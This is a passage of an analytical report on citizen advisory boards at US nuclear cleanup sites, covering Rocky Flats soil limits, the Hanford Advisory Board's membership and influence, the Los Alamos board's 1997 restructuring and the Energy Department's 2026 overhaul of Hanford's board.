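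Both accounts seem right about different decisions. The citizens won a much lower limit for the soil people would actually touch, which is more than Fernald's board can show against an unwilling agency. They did not decide the budget, the time horizon or the site's future user, and those choices restricted what any recalculation could achieve. If Moore is right about the cost, the concession also cost the department less than a 92 per cent cut in the limit suggests. Still, in a GAO survey of 58 current and former members of the site board and a coalition of local governments, 23 of the 25 who replied thought their groups had improved the cleanup.

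### Who chooses the experts

The oversight panel's technical review was independent in most respects. The panel directed RAC's work, and the site board, rather than the department, managed the contract. But the department funded the review and decided which question it could address.

More usually, the site's management chooses the scientists, as it did for a study of how plutonium moves through soil. In May 1995 Iggy Litaor, a scientist working under contract at the site, measured unexpected movement of plutonium during heavy rain. Kaiser-Hill ended his contract soon afterwards. In 1996 the site's management appointed a new panel of scientists to study the subject. Moore complained that the public had no part in choosing them and that two of the four had already written a critical review of Litaor's work. These objections were fair, but according to ITRC, the study still found that the 1996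 soil levels might fail to protect streams in some parts of the site.

The department created the coalition of local governments in 1999, and the site board lost its local-government members to the new group. Moore thought the department wanted a more pliable body than the board. But the coalition also hired consultants, for four technical reviews, some of which changed decisions. One consultant warned that the department was letting a holding pond get so full that a storm could force the release of untested water, and the department agreed to keep the level lower. Another consultant wanted a barrier in the cover of an old landfill to stop burrowing animals from bringing waste to the surface. The department and the regulators refused, saying that the cover already met the legal requirements and the slope was too steep to attract such animals.

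Campaigners also had a source of money outside the department's control. Thirty-nine peace and environmental groups had sued the department over its national cleanup plans, and it settled in December 1998. According to Tri-Valley CAREs, one of the plaintiffs, it did so to avoid being held in contempt of court (*Big Win for Environmentalists in DOE Lawsuit*, 1998). The settlement created the Citizens' Monitoring and Technical Assessment Fund, with $6.25 million for non-profit groups and tribes to commission scientific reviews of the weapons sites. RESOLVE, a neutral mediation organisation, ran the fund, and recipients could publicise their findings but could not spend the money on lawsuits, lobbying or fundraising (CPEO, 2000).

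Recipients did not need the department's permission to ask a question, which was an important advantage over the oversight panel, but the department had no particular obligation to read their answers. The fund was temporary. Clark University's *MTA Fund Collection* lists six rounds of grants, whereas the citizens' council that watches oil companies in Alaska's Prince William Sound has a continuing research budget. In the last round, the Rocky Mountain Peace and Justice Center received money for *Rocky Flats Environmental Technology Site* (Chappell 2005), an evaluation of how the department and its contractor sampled soil in the future refuge.

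### Checking the cleaned soil

A strict action level protects people only if the measurements used in the cleanup are reliable. Kaiser-Hill collected most of them, and it could earn up to $560 million in incentive fees by finishing early and cheaply. It declared the work complete in October 2005.

GAO found the contractor's controls on data quality robust and judged the overall measures for assessing the cleanup adequate. But the department had not carried out the independent assessments of those controls that its own quality plan required. One official could not explain why, and said only that staff reviewed documents and discussed problems with the contractor as they arose. EPA and Colorado had approved the plan, but their officials did not know about the requirement. EPA conceded that the assessments would have increased its confidence in the data. Colorado replied that the omission had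 little effect, because state staff had reviewed the data and taken some water and building samples of their own.

The department had also asked the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, one of its own facilities, to verify the cleanup of radioactive soil. The plan included a complete scan of certain areas, as a consultant to the local governments had advised. The department then cancelled two checks, one on the accuracy of the contractor's aerial and ground scans and one on how the contractor had followed up the results. Officials told GAO that the extra information would not have justified finishing the work, but they had no record of how they had reached that decision and had not explained it to the public. GAO published these findings in July 2006, a month after the site board closed.

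## Hanford: how the broadest board worked and what its advice changed

While the citizens at Rocky Flats concentrated on a single number, the site board at Hanford, in Washington State, has had to follow hundreds of decisions. The site covers 560 square miles beside the Columbia River. Its reactors made most of the plutonium in the US arsenal and left 56 million gallons of radioactive waste in 177 underground tanks. *Hanford Cleanup Priorities* (Sutton, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), a draft by board members, quotes the Energy Department's estimate that active cleanup will last until 2086 and cost $354 billion, or as much as $579 billion if risks and price rises increase the cost.

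The Hanford Advisory Board issued its first advice in June 1994. It advised the Department of Energy, the EPA and Washington State's Department of Ecology, the three agencies that had signed a 1989 cleanup agreement known as the Tri-Party Agreement. This section describes the board as it existed until mid-2026, before the Department of Energy announced a restructuring.

### Who had a seat

The Keystone Center, which had run the national dialogue on federal cleanups, designed the board in 1993. It interviewed local people and interest groups and proposed seats for those with a "clearly definable stake" in the cleanup. For example, Oregon qualified because contamination threatened the Columbia River. Keystone did not explain why some interests got more seats than others.

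Sager and Zakaras (2014), in *The Hanford Advisory Board*, listed the membership in 2012, when 37 people served and one seat was vacant.

| Interest | Members in 2012 |
|---|---|
| Local governments | 7 |
| Hanford workforce | 5 |
| Regional citizen, environmental and public-interest groups | 5 |
| Federal and state agencies (liaisons) | 5 |
| Public at large | 4 |
| Tribal governments | 3 |
| State of Oregon | 2 |
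| Public health | 2 |
| Universities | 2 |
| Local business | 1 |
| Local environmental interests | 1 |

Most of these were organisational seats, whose holders were supposed to consult the groups they represented. According to Sager and Zakaras, no other site board reserved voting seats in this way. By 2026 the Exchange Monitor counted 28 seats for particular interests or organisations and 10 for the public at large. About 70 people took part, including alternates, according to *DOE overhauls the longtime Hanford Nuclear Reservation advisory board* (Frost, 2026).

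*An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Local Site-Specific Advisory Boards* (Bradbury and Branch, 1999) explains that the Yakama, Nez Perce and Umatilla were reluctant to take part as stakeholders because they had treaty interests in the site and dealt with the department as sovereign nations. All three tribes eventually took seats on the board.

When an organisational seat fell vacant, the group concerned could nominate up to three people. The three agencies could interview the nominees, and the department made the final appointment. This gave the department a great deal of formal control, but people who knew the board told Sager and Zakaras that the department seldom used it. The one exception they heard about involved at-large seats, when the department picked two people from 19 applicants without discussing the choice with the board or explaining it.

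In 2012 Hanford's board was also the only site board without term limits, and several members had served since it began. Members estimated that even a well-educated newcomer needed two to four years to become fluent in the technical language. The board later lost the advantage of having such long-serving members. Members now serve at most three two-year terms, and nine left together in August 2025, including representatives of Benton County, two cities and the Nez Perce Tribe.

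### Agreement between opponents

The board made its important decisions by consensus, which it defined loosely. Members could support a proposal fully, accept it with reservations, or disagree but choose not to block it. The rules also allowed majority and minority opinions, but the board very rarely used them.

Reaching consensus was hard because members wanted different things. Those from the workforce and the nearby cities of Richland, Kennewick and Pasco tended to favour nuclear power and wanted to keep nuclear jobs. In 1997 the department and its contractors employed about 11,000 people and accounted, directly and indirectly, for up to 67 per cent of local wage income. Environmental groups from Seattle and Portland tended to distrust the department. When a discussion stalled, the facilitator often had the members who disagreed most work out a text together and bring it back.

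Several people told Sager and Zakaras that the department took advice more seriously when both camps had signed it, because officials could not dismiss it as the opinion of activists. But the rule that both camps had to agree could also keep the board from criticising the department strongly in public.

Committees did most of the preparation. For each subject, a member volunteered as "issue manager" and led a small drafting team. The full board could adopt the draft, return it to the committee or take other action. In 1998 the board met eight times a year for two days at a time. The Hanford Site's *Full Board Meeting Information* lists four meetings in 2024 and three in 2025, when a government shutdown also disrupted the schedule.

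The three agencies had promised to send senior managers to meetings and to each answer formal advice in writing, although they sometimes replied jointly. The regulators' presence also gave members a second opinion on what the department told them, and one member thought it made the board harder to capture.

### One piece of advice, from draft to reply

In August 2025 the board adopted its 322nd piece of advice, on the 324 Building, a former laboratory 1,000 feet from the Columbia and less than a mile from Richland. Highly radioactive liquid spilled there in the 1980s, and in 2010 investigators found dangerous levels of radiation in the soil underneath. The original plan was to remove the soil by remote control from inside the building, which would shield the workers, and then demolish the building. In 2022 the department discovered contamination that its excavator could not reach.

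The department now preferred to demolish the building first and then dig under a temporary enclosure. It estimated that this would take 8.5 years and cost $202 million, compared with 12 years and $438 million for the original option (ANS, *Hanford proposes “decoupled” approach to remediating former chem lab*, 2025).

Sixteen people drafted the advice, led by Tom Sicilia of Oregon's energy department. They included people from a union council, the Yakama Nation, Benton County and environmental groups, and they could not agree which option was better. Some worried that workers in the enclosure would face airborne dust, heat and less shielding from the soil. The team therefore took no side and listed precautions for the department to consider whichever option it chose.

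The full board discussed the draft on 13 August. According to the Hanford Advisory Board's *Full Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), members added fire to the list of hazards and asked the department to learn from similar projects at other weapons sites as well as at Hanford. They rewrote the passages on waste types to focus on what the on-site landfill may accept. They decided not to address acceptable cleanup levels, because that would have affected the 2013 cleanup decision. The Yakama Nation thought much of the waste was legally high-level waste, which the landfill could not take. The Nation joined the consensus but attached a statement that it was still discussing the classification with the agencies.

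The Hanford Advisory Board's final text, *Path Forward for the 324 Building Removal and Remediation* (2025), contains six recommendations. In one, the board asks that a place to store and treat any waste the landfill cannot accept be ready before work starts. In another, it asks the agencies to check that there are still enough monitoring wells as conditions change.

The agencies replied on 22 December, 130 days after the board sent its letter, against a department target of 90. In their *Response to Hanford Advisory Board Advice #322* (2025), the department and EPA thanked the board, summarised its points and said they would answer public comments and advice in the final decision. They did not commit to any of the six recommendations. The final decision, DOE and EPA's *Record of Decision Amendment for the Hanford 300 Area Superfund Site* (2026), is dated 17 June 2026, ten months after the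 advice.

The need for consensus kept the board from taking a position on the main question before the agencies. A position might have come too late anyway. Earlier in the August meeting, with five days of public comment left, EPA's regional administrator had told members that EPA supported demolishing the building first.

### Where members got their information

Members learned much of what they knew from the agencies they advised. In Tri-Cities Business News' *Board balances year of transitions with progress* (2026), the board's chair and vice-chair describe briefings on the 324 Building, a tour of a full-size model of new waste-treatment equipment and an emergency exercise that simulated an airliner crashing into a group of waste tanks. Committees could also request data and presentations. In 2025 the tank-waste committee asked for the results of an environmental test and a briefing on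 transporting waste off the site.

But members knew a good deal themselves. Some were former Hanford engineers or academic scientists, and others could draw on the staff of a state agency, tribe or campaign group. At the August meeting Sicilia asked whether water sprayed to control dust during demolition might wash contamination towards the river, since the building had been keeping the soil dry. The department's representative agreed this was a serious concern and said the department was looking at ways to suppress dust without water.

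This expertise let the board write detailed criticisms of documents such as a 6,000-page environmental study of the waste tanks. Members without a technical background were useful too, because the experts had to explain themselves in ordinary language. In the 1990s committees could also obtain independent technical help. But agency officials told Sager and Zakaras that technical advice was not really the board's job, and they doubted that it was much use.

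Access to information was a recurring complaint. The first members had made early and open access a condition of joining, and by 1998 members generally thought the department had become better at sharing information before it made decisions. In 2002 that progress seemed to be in danger. For *An Evaluation of DOE-EM Public Participation Programs* (2003), Bradbury, Branch and Malone interviewed people at Hanford and six other sites. Many complained that headquarters had not consulted them before a major review of the cleanup programme, or about budget priorities and plans to speed up the work. Some also feared new restrictions on information. The study pools most of its findings across the sites, so it is hard to tell how strongly people at Hanford felt.

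Other problems were specific to Hanford. In 2009 the board again asked the agencies not to agree to long cleanup delays before publishing a full estimate of the cleanup's cost and schedule. In its *TPA Change Package* (2013), the board thanked them for agreeing to consider advice that would arrive after public comment had closed. The board met only every month or two and needed time to draft its advice, so a short comment period could easily end before the advice was ready.

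In February 2026 the board requested a briefing on how efforts to save time and money would affect the cleanup. The department and EPA called a separate briefing "premature" in *Hanford Advisory Board February 19, 2026, Consensus Advice No. 323* (2026) and offered to share progress during their regular updates. Two months later, the board's *Build and Maintain Community Support for Tank Waste Mission* (2026) asked the agencies to involve the public while they were making a decision, "not just after the decision is made".

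### What happened to 395 recommendations

The philosopher Alex Sager and the political scientist Alex Zakaras did the most detailed study of the board's influence. Between March and October 2012 they held 17 interviews with 16 people: eight board members, a former member, two officials from each of the three agencies and a local reporter. They started with people in responsible positions, such as committee chairs, and asked them who else knew the board well. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but over half of the interviewees had given their own time to the board and may have been inclined to think it worthwhile.

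They also read the board's advice from 1994, 1995, 2001, 2006 and 2011, together with the department's replies. A single letter could contain from one to more than twenty recommendations, so they classified the reply to each recommendation separately.

| Department's reply | Meaning | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | It did not address the point | 117 | 30% |
| Agree (already doing) | It agreed a change was needed but said it had made it | 71 | 18% |
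| Disagree | It rejected the point | 51 | 13% |
| Agree (general) | It agreed, often vaguely, without planning a change | 44 | 11% |
| Unclear | Its position was not clear | 41 | 10% |
| Mixed | It was partly willing to consider the point and partly opposed | 26 | 7% |
| Agree to change | It clearly intended to change what it was doing | 16 | 4% |
| Will consider | It promised to think about the point | 16 | 4% |
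| Disagree (already done) | It saw no need to change because it thought it had met the concern | 13 | 3% |
| Total | | 395 | 100% |

Sager and Zakaras say the board has influence when the department acts differently than it would have without the board, in a direction the board wanted. "Agree to change" is the only category that shows this directly. If the department was already doing what the board recommended, it might have done so anyway, and it can express general agreement without changing what it does. The interviews suggested that vague replies usually did not lead to later action.

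The three kinds of agreement together cover 131 recommendations, or 33 per cent, eight times the figure for "agree to change". An agency that reports how much advice it has "accepted" could therefore make a board look much more influential than it is. Most of the 16 promised changes concerned how the department involved the public rather than the cleanup itself.

The 4 per cent is a rough measure. It covers five years out of nearly twenty and counts promises, which the department may not have kept. It could also be too low. Some of the 71 things the department was "already doing" may have begun while the board was discussing its advice, and counting only first replies misses any later change of mind. The duty to respond was weak in practice, since the department said nothing about almost a third of the recommendations.

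### Beryllium, and a risk assessment

The people interviewed could name few cases in which formal advice had clearly changed a decision. The one they mentioned most often was about beryllium, a light metal used in reactors. Breathing its dust can trigger an immune reaction that scars the lungs, sometimes fatally.

On 3 April 2009 the board sent the department two letters about beryllium. In the first, it warned that contamination might be more widespread than the department realised and that 42 per cent of Hanford workers had been exposed. It cited 27 confirmed cases of chronic beryllium disease and 88 of beryllium sensitivity. The board wanted the department to test buildings it had assumed were clean, keep exposure as low as reasonably achievable and teach current and former workers about the danger. The second letter covered compensation and obstacles to treatment.

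The department took five months to answer. It praised Hanford's safety record, pointed out that its rules were stricter than those in private industry and maintained that it had already dealt with all reasonable concerns. The board wrote again in February 2010, objecting that the department had ignored two earlier independent reviews and was using its own headquarters staff for a new one. The board said workers should have helped choose the reviewers.

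Annette Cary, a reporter at the *Tri-City Herald*, attended the meeting where members first raised the problem and drew heavily on the board's work in the articles that followed. On 18 November 2010, more than nineteen months after the first letters, the department replied in detail and promised to meet many of the board's demands. It eventually carried out most of them.

This was a real change that the department had resisted, but the board had help from independent reviewers, a persistent reporter and a community that cared about Hanford's workers. One interviewee gave much of the credit to a single board member who kept raising the subject. The case also shows a limit of the coding. The beryllium letters fall outside the five sampled years, but if Sager and Zakaras had included 2009, they would probably have counted the department's first reply as a rejection, even though it later changed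 course.

The board had no such success with advice 246, which recommended a different method for the baseline risk assessment of the land along the river. Such an assessment estimates how much harm contamination could do without further cleanup, so the choice of method affects how much cleanup seems necessary. The department kept its existing method, replying that it already covered the board's concerns. Sager and Zakaras use this reply as their example of "disagree (already done)".

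The department's first answer on beryllium had been much the same. The pressure that followed probably made the difference. Sick workers lead to news stories and union grievances, whereas few people outside the board would have followed an argument about risk methods. The department may have been right about the method, and Sager and Zakaras do not try to settle such technical disputes.

### Influence before the letter

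Much of the board's influence seems to have come before it issued formal advice. Officials took early ideas to committee meetings, and several people reported that the department often adjusted a proposal if the committee reacted badly. By the time the full board adopted advice, officials usually had a definite plan and were much less willing to change it. One member said the board often issued formal advice only when the committee and the department had failed to agree. If so, the 395 recommendations include a disproportionate number of the board's defeats, and the 4 per cent figure understates its influence.

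This explanation is hard to verify because informal influence leaves little evidence. The claim rests on interviews, some of them with members who would like to think they had made a difference. But officials did give a plausible motive for listening to the board. One regulator called it a "canary in the coal mine" because its reaction warned the agencies of a public row before it started.

Officials also used the board in arguments with one another. EPA and the state could tell the department that they had a duty to listen to the public and could not ignore the board. Local department staff sometimes cited the board's objections when they disagreed with instructions from Washington, D.C.

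### Bureaucratic domination

Sager and Zakaras think such boards matter because of the danger of bureaucratic domination. Drawing on the philosopher Henry Richardson, they say this occurs when officials have a lot of discretion and the interests of the people affected do not adequately constrain it. It can happen without malice. Officials at Hanford were making plutonium for national defence, which many people considered a legitimate aim, when they released radioactive iodine into the air between 1944 and 1957 without telling the people living downwind.

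Elections do not give citizens enough control over an agency, because voters cannot dismiss its officials and legislators cannot follow every technical decision. Officials also know more than anyone who might challenge them, and can mislead people by leaving things out. Contractors add another layer of organisations with their own interests. Citizens therefore need to be able to judge what an agency is doing and put pressure on it when it neglects their interests.

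Agencies usually say they consult the public to learn about local conditions and values, or to avoid opposition and lawsuits. A board with no power could serve both purposes, but it would not reduce domination. Sager and Zakaras argue that Hanford's board did reduce domination, by producing reliable information that the public could use and by bringing together organisations that could cause trouble for the department. They attribute this to the board's seats for organisations, its members' long service, its early contact with officials and the presence of three agencies.

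Lynn and Kartez, sceptics whose 1995 paper Sager and Zakaras discuss, think advisory committees can have the opposite effect. An agency creates and influences the committee, so members tend to adopt the agency's goals. The committee then helps "to rationalize established power" by making it look as if the public had shared in the agency's decisions. On this view, a board can be worse than none, because people who might have protested assume they are already represented.

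Some of the evidence from Hanford supports the sceptics. The department ignored or rejected many recommendations, yet could still point to a large and diverse board as proof that it was listening. Members and regulators familiar with other sites agreed that many of the department's boards simply endorsed its aims. At Hanford, some members avoided criticising the department because their communities needed its jobs or because they wanted to keep officials' trust.

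The beryllium case is hard to fit into the sceptical account, because the board's work helped create public opposition that the department then had to deal with. Journalists have continued to depend on the board. Cary relied on it more heavily after budget cuts at the *Tri-City Herald*. Anna King, a reporter who has covered Hanford for nearly twenty years, said in the radio interview accompanying Frost's article that the press often first hears of a problem at the board's meetings. So the board probably does limit bureaucratic domination, provided that reporters, unions and campaigners use what it finds. Sager and Zakaras concede that the board cannot replace public pressure.

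### Fewer letters

The board issued 326 pieces of advice in 32 years, but the pace fell. It averaged about 14 a year up to February 2013, when it had reached number 264, and fewer than five a year over the next thirteen years. The Hanford Site lists one piece for 2023, five for 2024, three for 2025 and four for the first four months of 2026. Fewer meetings left less time for drafting, but some decline is natural as agencies settle the large questions, and a shorter list may also reflect better priorities.

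In 2025 the board advised on cleanup priorities, the safety of commuting workers and the 324 Building. In February 2026 it adopted advice on cutting the cost and length of the cleanup and on building trust through public involvement. In April it advised on outreach for future waste shipments and, at the agencies' request, on keeping public support for the treatment of tank waste. Three of the four pieces of advice in 2026 were mainly about communication, the subject on which the department had always found it easiest to agree.

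The replies varied in quality. The Department of Energy and EPA answered the ten recommendations in the advice on costs with one short letter of general agreement. The Washington State Department of Ecology's *Department of Ecology Response to Hanford Cleanup Priorities* (2026) answered each recommendation separately, though it mostly endorsed them and left the requested briefing to the Department of Energy.

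The federal agencies were more specific about public involvement. In DOE and EPA's *Hanford Advisory Board Consensus Advice No. 324, Building Trust through Public Involvement* (2026), DOE promised to send members meeting notices to pass on to their groups. The board had also raised the problem of childcare, and DOE said it would make colouring pages for children who come to meetings. All three Tri-Party Agreement agencies replied to the advice on waste shipments in *Hanford Advisory Board April 30, 2026, Consensus Advice No. 325* (2026), where DOE and the state promised to forward the advice to the federal office that handles transport.

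Oregon consented to the April advice on tank waste but attached a statement. Oregon noted that although the board had a quorum, the consensus left out people still waiting for the department to process their appointments.

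## Los Alamos and Hanford: boards remade by the agency they advised

The appointments Oregon was waiting for in April 2026 had still not been made in August, when the Energy Department announced it would replace Hanford's board with a smaller one of a different kind. The department had done something similar at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1997. The effects there are better documented because evaluators visited the new board within about a year of its first meetings.

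### A first board at a weapons laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory has designed nuclear weapons since 1943 and was still doing so when the department set up a site board there. For fiscal year 1999 the department requested $893 million for the laboratory's defence work and $78 million for environmental management, the only part the board could advise on. The laboratory employed about 9,200 contract staff. The surrounding region included ten Pueblos (Native American communities) and old Hispanic villages. Many people there depended on the laboratory economically but distrusted it, partly because it was secretive and had been built on private land.

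The first board was formed fairly independently. After 31 public-interest groups met in 1993, the department set up an independent committee to find members. The committee wrote to more than 2,000 people, advertised in the local media and held public meetings in several places. Residents who commented on its plans wanted the board to be autonomous and free of conflicts of interest. The department approved the committee's list in May 1995, and the board met from that September until August 1997.

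The board soon ran into trouble over its scope. People had no other forum for complaints about the laboratory, so they brought the board concerns about weapons production, hiring and firing, land transfers and local poverty as well as waste. One person told the evaluators that "everyone tried to get through the door at once". Members could not agree on what the board should cover, either among themselves or with the department, whose staff had little experience of working with the public.

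### The restructuring of 1997

In 1997 the Secretary of Energy ended the service of the members whose two-year terms expired that year. The board stopped meeting, and the department took over selecting members. Headquarters asked local governments, Pueblos and community groups for names, and the department's Los Alamos office chose eight replacements. The office looked for people with an interest in environmental management and in the laboratory's environmental problems, a record of community service and an ability to work in a team.

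These qualities were reasonable, but none ensured a balance of viewpoints, and an official could easily decide that a persistent critic was bad at teamwork. The department also said its local office would continue to recruit and select members. No other site board gave the department such a large continuing role.

The department's exact reasons for acting are unclear, because current and former members gave the evaluators conflicting accounts of the board's first two years. The most likely reason is the long dispute over scope. The department wanted advice on cleanup and had some cause to be frustrated. Some former members thought the department had silenced them and the wider community. Several sued, but a court dismissed the case and they did not appeal. The dispute disrupted the board's work for more than a year.

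Some of the remaining original members resigned or gradually stopped participating during 1998, and the last terms expired that December. By January 1999 the board had replaced its entire membership within a year, which had not happened at any other site.

### How the new board worked

The evaluators came from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the department, and visited in October and December 1998. They found the board better organised than the first. It had approved by-laws, a budget and a work plan, and had set up four committees. One committee had formally asked the department for information, and members were waiting to see whether the department would supply it. The board was ethnically diverse, with four of its 13 members coming from Pueblos.

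The board was much less diverse in its connections to the department. Seven members, a majority, had ties through their work: three worked for the laboratory, one had worked there before, and three held jobs in tribal environmental offices that the department paid for. The tribal staff may well have put their tribes' interests first, but people the evaluators interviewed still complained that a "citizens' board" had turned into a "DOE board".

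The evaluators also had other concerns about the board. The chair had ties to the laboratory, and one member described the board as "very compliant". Members had decided to settle recommendations by formal vote instead of consensus. Voting was quicker but made it easier to pass over a minority. The chair reconsidered after meeting the chairs of other site boards in September 1998, and the board then drafted an amendment to restore consensus.

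The Los Alamos board's outreach committee included department staff and someone from the laboratory's community relations office, and it tried to place positive articles about the board in the local press. The by-laws required the board to send its recommendations only to the department, although the state regulator might get a copy as a courtesy. Unlike Hanford, Los Alamos had no cleanup agreement with deadlines and penalties, so the regulators had less power over the department in any case.

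The evaluators thought few members saw a need for more independence or for critics on the board. Department staff did not know how to give up the control they had taken. The evaluators had found the conditions for capture, but could not yet say whether these had changed the board's recommendations, because the new board had made too little progress on cleanup issues for them to judge its advice or the department's replies. Their criticism is fairly credible because they were working for the department, which had an interest in hearing that the restructuring had succeeded.

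The new members mostly wanted to help with the cleanup. This avoided the argument about weapons that had divided the first board, but cleanup was only a small part of the laboratory's work. By 2001 environmental management accounted for only about 4 per cent of the department's funding there, according to Bradbury and colleagues. The board had more support by then, with an office in Santa Fe and three contract staff, one of whom gave technical advice. It was less good at keeping the public informed. In January 2002 the latest full-meeting minutes on its website were from the previous May.

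The board still exists. A Federal Register notice announced a virtual meeting for 19 March 2026 and gave a department email address for the board's executive director.

### Earlier attempts to change Hanford's board

At Hanford the department moved more slowly and met more resistance. Cascade PBS's *Is the Department of Energy trying to smother Hanford critique?* (2012) describes three attempts to change the board. In 2003 the department called the board inefficient and too dominated by special interests, and wanted to limit the subjects it could address. The board, EPA and the state's Department of Ecology rejected this description.

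The department tried again in 2008. The board accepted term limits on condition that it could ask for extensions. The department granted nearly every request, so the limits had little effect. That June, the department, EPA and the state also signed a memorandum of understanding on the board's make-up.

In September 2012 a department official told the board that headquarters would enforce the term limits and seek more women and ethnic minority members. Susan Leckband, the chair at the time, admitted that members tended to be older, white and male, but she suspected that the department really wanted "cheerleaders". Paul Seidler, the department's director of external affairs, denied wanting to stifle the board and said the aim was to hold it to the same rules as the other site boards. He was not keen on term limits himself and did not object to extensions.

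EPA's manager at Hanford publicly defended the board in 2012, as the agency had in 2003. The state did not oppose term limits in principle, but asked the department to stagger the departures so the board would not lose its most experienced members all at once. The regulators could not overrule the department on membership, but they made it harder for headquarters to present the change as an internal matter.

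### Waiting for approval

In 2017 the board stopped meeting for months because headquarters had not approved the terms of half its members. King reported in *Hanford Advisory Board Cools Heels Waiting For Energy Department* that the board had last met in early June and had no meeting scheduled for October. The department said it was "close" to settling the membership but did not explain the delay. Members feared they were missing the chance to comment on Hanford's budget and on a plan to fill a large tunnel with grout.

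A longer delay began after 1 October 2024, the last date on which the department approved new members, according to the radio interview that accompanied Frost's article. By 16 October 2025, the board's roster listed neither a member nor an alternate for the Tri-City Development Council, a local business group (Hanford Advisory Board, 2025). Two of the five seats for regional citizen and environmental groups were completely empty, and so was one of the two for public health. The department was probably not to blame for every vacancy, since some empty seats had no organisation assigned to them.

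By February 2026 about a dozen new and continuing members were waiting to start terms that should have begun the previous October. They could take part in some of the board's work but not in its formal advice, according to King (2026) in *Hanford Advisory Board stymied by slow federal government approvals*. The board was still recruiting in January, when *Hanford Advisory Board Seeking New Members* (2026), a notice from the Hanford contractor Central Plateau Cleanup Company, invited volunteers to advise "federal and state agencies".

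In May, Susan Coleman, the board's co-chair, told department leaders that the remaining members' terms would run out in the autumn. "On Oct. 1 we won't have a board because we're all in the packet," Coleman said, meaning the set of names awaiting approval. *Hanford advisory group warns membership delays may jeopardize its work* (Beaver, 2026) also reports that Kelly Snyder, the department official responsible for the board, acknowledged that reviews were taking longer and said confirmations were on the way for Hanford and Savannah River. The department had recently confirmed new members at Oak Ridge.

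Snyder's answer makes it less likely that the department was delaying Hanford's appointments in particular, since another site was also waiting. But the confirmations the board expected did not arrive before the department changed the whole system.

### The announcement of 12 August

Ray Geimer, the department's manager at Hanford, told the board at its regular meeting on 12 August 2026 that about 20 members, all at-large, would replace its 38 seats from 1 October. Tom Sicilia, of Oregon's energy department, said the room fell silent, which was unusual for this board.

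In a letter the same day, the department gave about 60 days' notice that it was ending the 2008 memorandum and said it was open to negotiating a new one. It said the three agencies had spent several months trying to revise the document but had failed to agree. The regulators therefore knew changes were coming, but Exchange Monitor reported that the board first heard of them at the meeting. Once the memorandum ended, the board would advise only the department, as the Los Alamos board had done since its restructuring.

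The announcement came less than nine months after Timothy Walsh, the Assistant Secretary in charge of the cleanup, wrote to the chairs of all the site boards. Walsh (2025) told them it was important that local people "continue to have a voice in the cleanup process" and named the boards as one way to give them that voice.

### The department's case

The Department of Energy's *DOE Strengthens Hanford Advisory Board, Empowers Local Community* (2026) gave three main reasons for the new model: it would match the seven other site boards, ensure compliance with the Federal Advisory Committee Act and the boards' charter, and give more weight to people living closest to Hanford.

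The first reason is accurate. Barber (2026), in *Following DOE cuts, HAB would be more like other EM panels*, compared the boards and found that the cut would bring Hanford's membership closer to that of the others. Hanford's organisational seats had also been unique. But consistency justifies the change only if the other boards work at least as well, and some of the people Sager and Zakaras interviewed doubted that they do.

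The legal argument is weaker. Hanford's board had organisational seats for about three decades while operating under the Act, so the Act can hardly have required the department to abolish them. The 2026 charter limits other governments to non-voting roles, but the department wrote the charter and could have made an exception for Hanford.

The third reason is stronger. At-large seats would rise from 10 to about 20, giving residents not backed by an organisation a better chance to serve. People in Richland would also be among the first to suffer from a serious accident. But a more local board could be less willing to criticise the department, because the nearest towns depend most on its jobs. It could also be less representative of people far downstream.

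Coleman, the board's chair, welcomed the change with some reservations. *US Department of Energy whittles down Hanford board* (King, 2026) reports that Coleman thought it could help a slow-moving board that was often unable to act. "There is a way for everyone to be involved", Coleman said, though it would differ from what people were used to. This position was practical, since Coleman had warned in May that there might soon be no board at all, and a board of 20 confirmed members can at least adopt advice. But the department had caused much of the paralysis by failing to confirm the members the board already had.

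### The objections

The state objected most strongly to how the Energy Department had made the decision. The state's Department of Ecology called the announcement the culmination of several years of "decide-announce-defend decision-making" and asked the Energy Department to reconsider. Ryan Miller, a spokesman for Ecology, said the board had let the state hear directly what people with very different interests agreed on. The state could still read whatever the new board wrote, but the board would no longer address its advice to the state.

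Environmental groups worried that the board would lose its critics. Nikolas Peterson, the director of the watchdog group Hanford Challenge, said the department had "wiped out the voices that hold them accountable" and that no labour voices or independent organisations would remain. This slightly overstates the change, because the charter still lets union members serve as individuals, though without a union's authority behind them. Simone Anter, a lawyer with the group Columbia Riverkeeper, pointed out that Hanford affects people downwind and downstream who would lose their representation.

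The change also affected the tribes' standing as governments. Under the new system, the department could appoint individual tribal members, who would speak only for themselves, and the tribes could send nonvoting liaisons. The *Community Relations Plan for the Hanford Federal Facility Agreement and Consent Order* (2002) had listed "full recognition of the treaty rights of affected tribes" among the policy issues for the board.

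Tribes had not always held ordinary seats. In 2002 the Yakama Nation and the Nez Perce were full members, while two Umatilla representatives took part *ex officio*. A liaison can also explain a tribe's position, and the role may suit a tribal government that does not want to be treated as one interest group among many. But a liaison cannot withhold consent, or qualify it as the Yakama Nation did over the 324 Building.

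### Who appoints the new members

News reports differed on who would choose the board. The Spokesman-Review named the White House in its headline, *‘Highly disrespectful.’ White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* (2026). In the radio interview, Anna King first said the White House would select the members, and later said the department and the White House would do so together. The department's announcement did not mention the White House.

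Under the charter, Walsh, as Assistant Secretary, appoints the members. The White House may have vetted the names or suggested some of them, which could help explain the long delays, but there is no firm public evidence of how much it was involved. Geimer told the board in August that the department was reviewing 25 candidates. Since there were about 20 places to fill, most of the selection had presumably happened before that list was drawn up.

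Department headquarters already had the final say on every member before August, so it is also slightly misleading to say that the power of appointment moved to the federal government that month. The organisations lost the right to nominate their own delegates, and the regulators lost their part in the process. In 2002, EPA and the state had recruited and nominated the at-large members. People at Hanford told Bradbury and colleagues that nomination by outside organisations made the board more independent and credible.

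It is unclear whether the new board has begun work. A news listing on the department's website, *Learn more about Advisory & Citizen Boards*, has two items from the five weeks after 1 October. One is an advisory board's letter supporting the reuse of federal assets. The other, from 3 November, says Walsh would join a virtual meeting of the site boards' chairs a week later. Neither names any new Hanford members.

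### How the department controls a board

In both cases the department changed who gave the advice, which was more effective than rejecting recommendations one at a time. A rejected recommendation stays on the record and the members who wrote it can raise it again, but new members may never propose it.

The department can run a board without this much control over appointments. At Oak Ridge in the late 1990s, an independent arbitrator picked a four-member panel, which screened candidates blind and recommended members to the department. The department could still reject a candidate, but it could not easily fill the board with people it liked.

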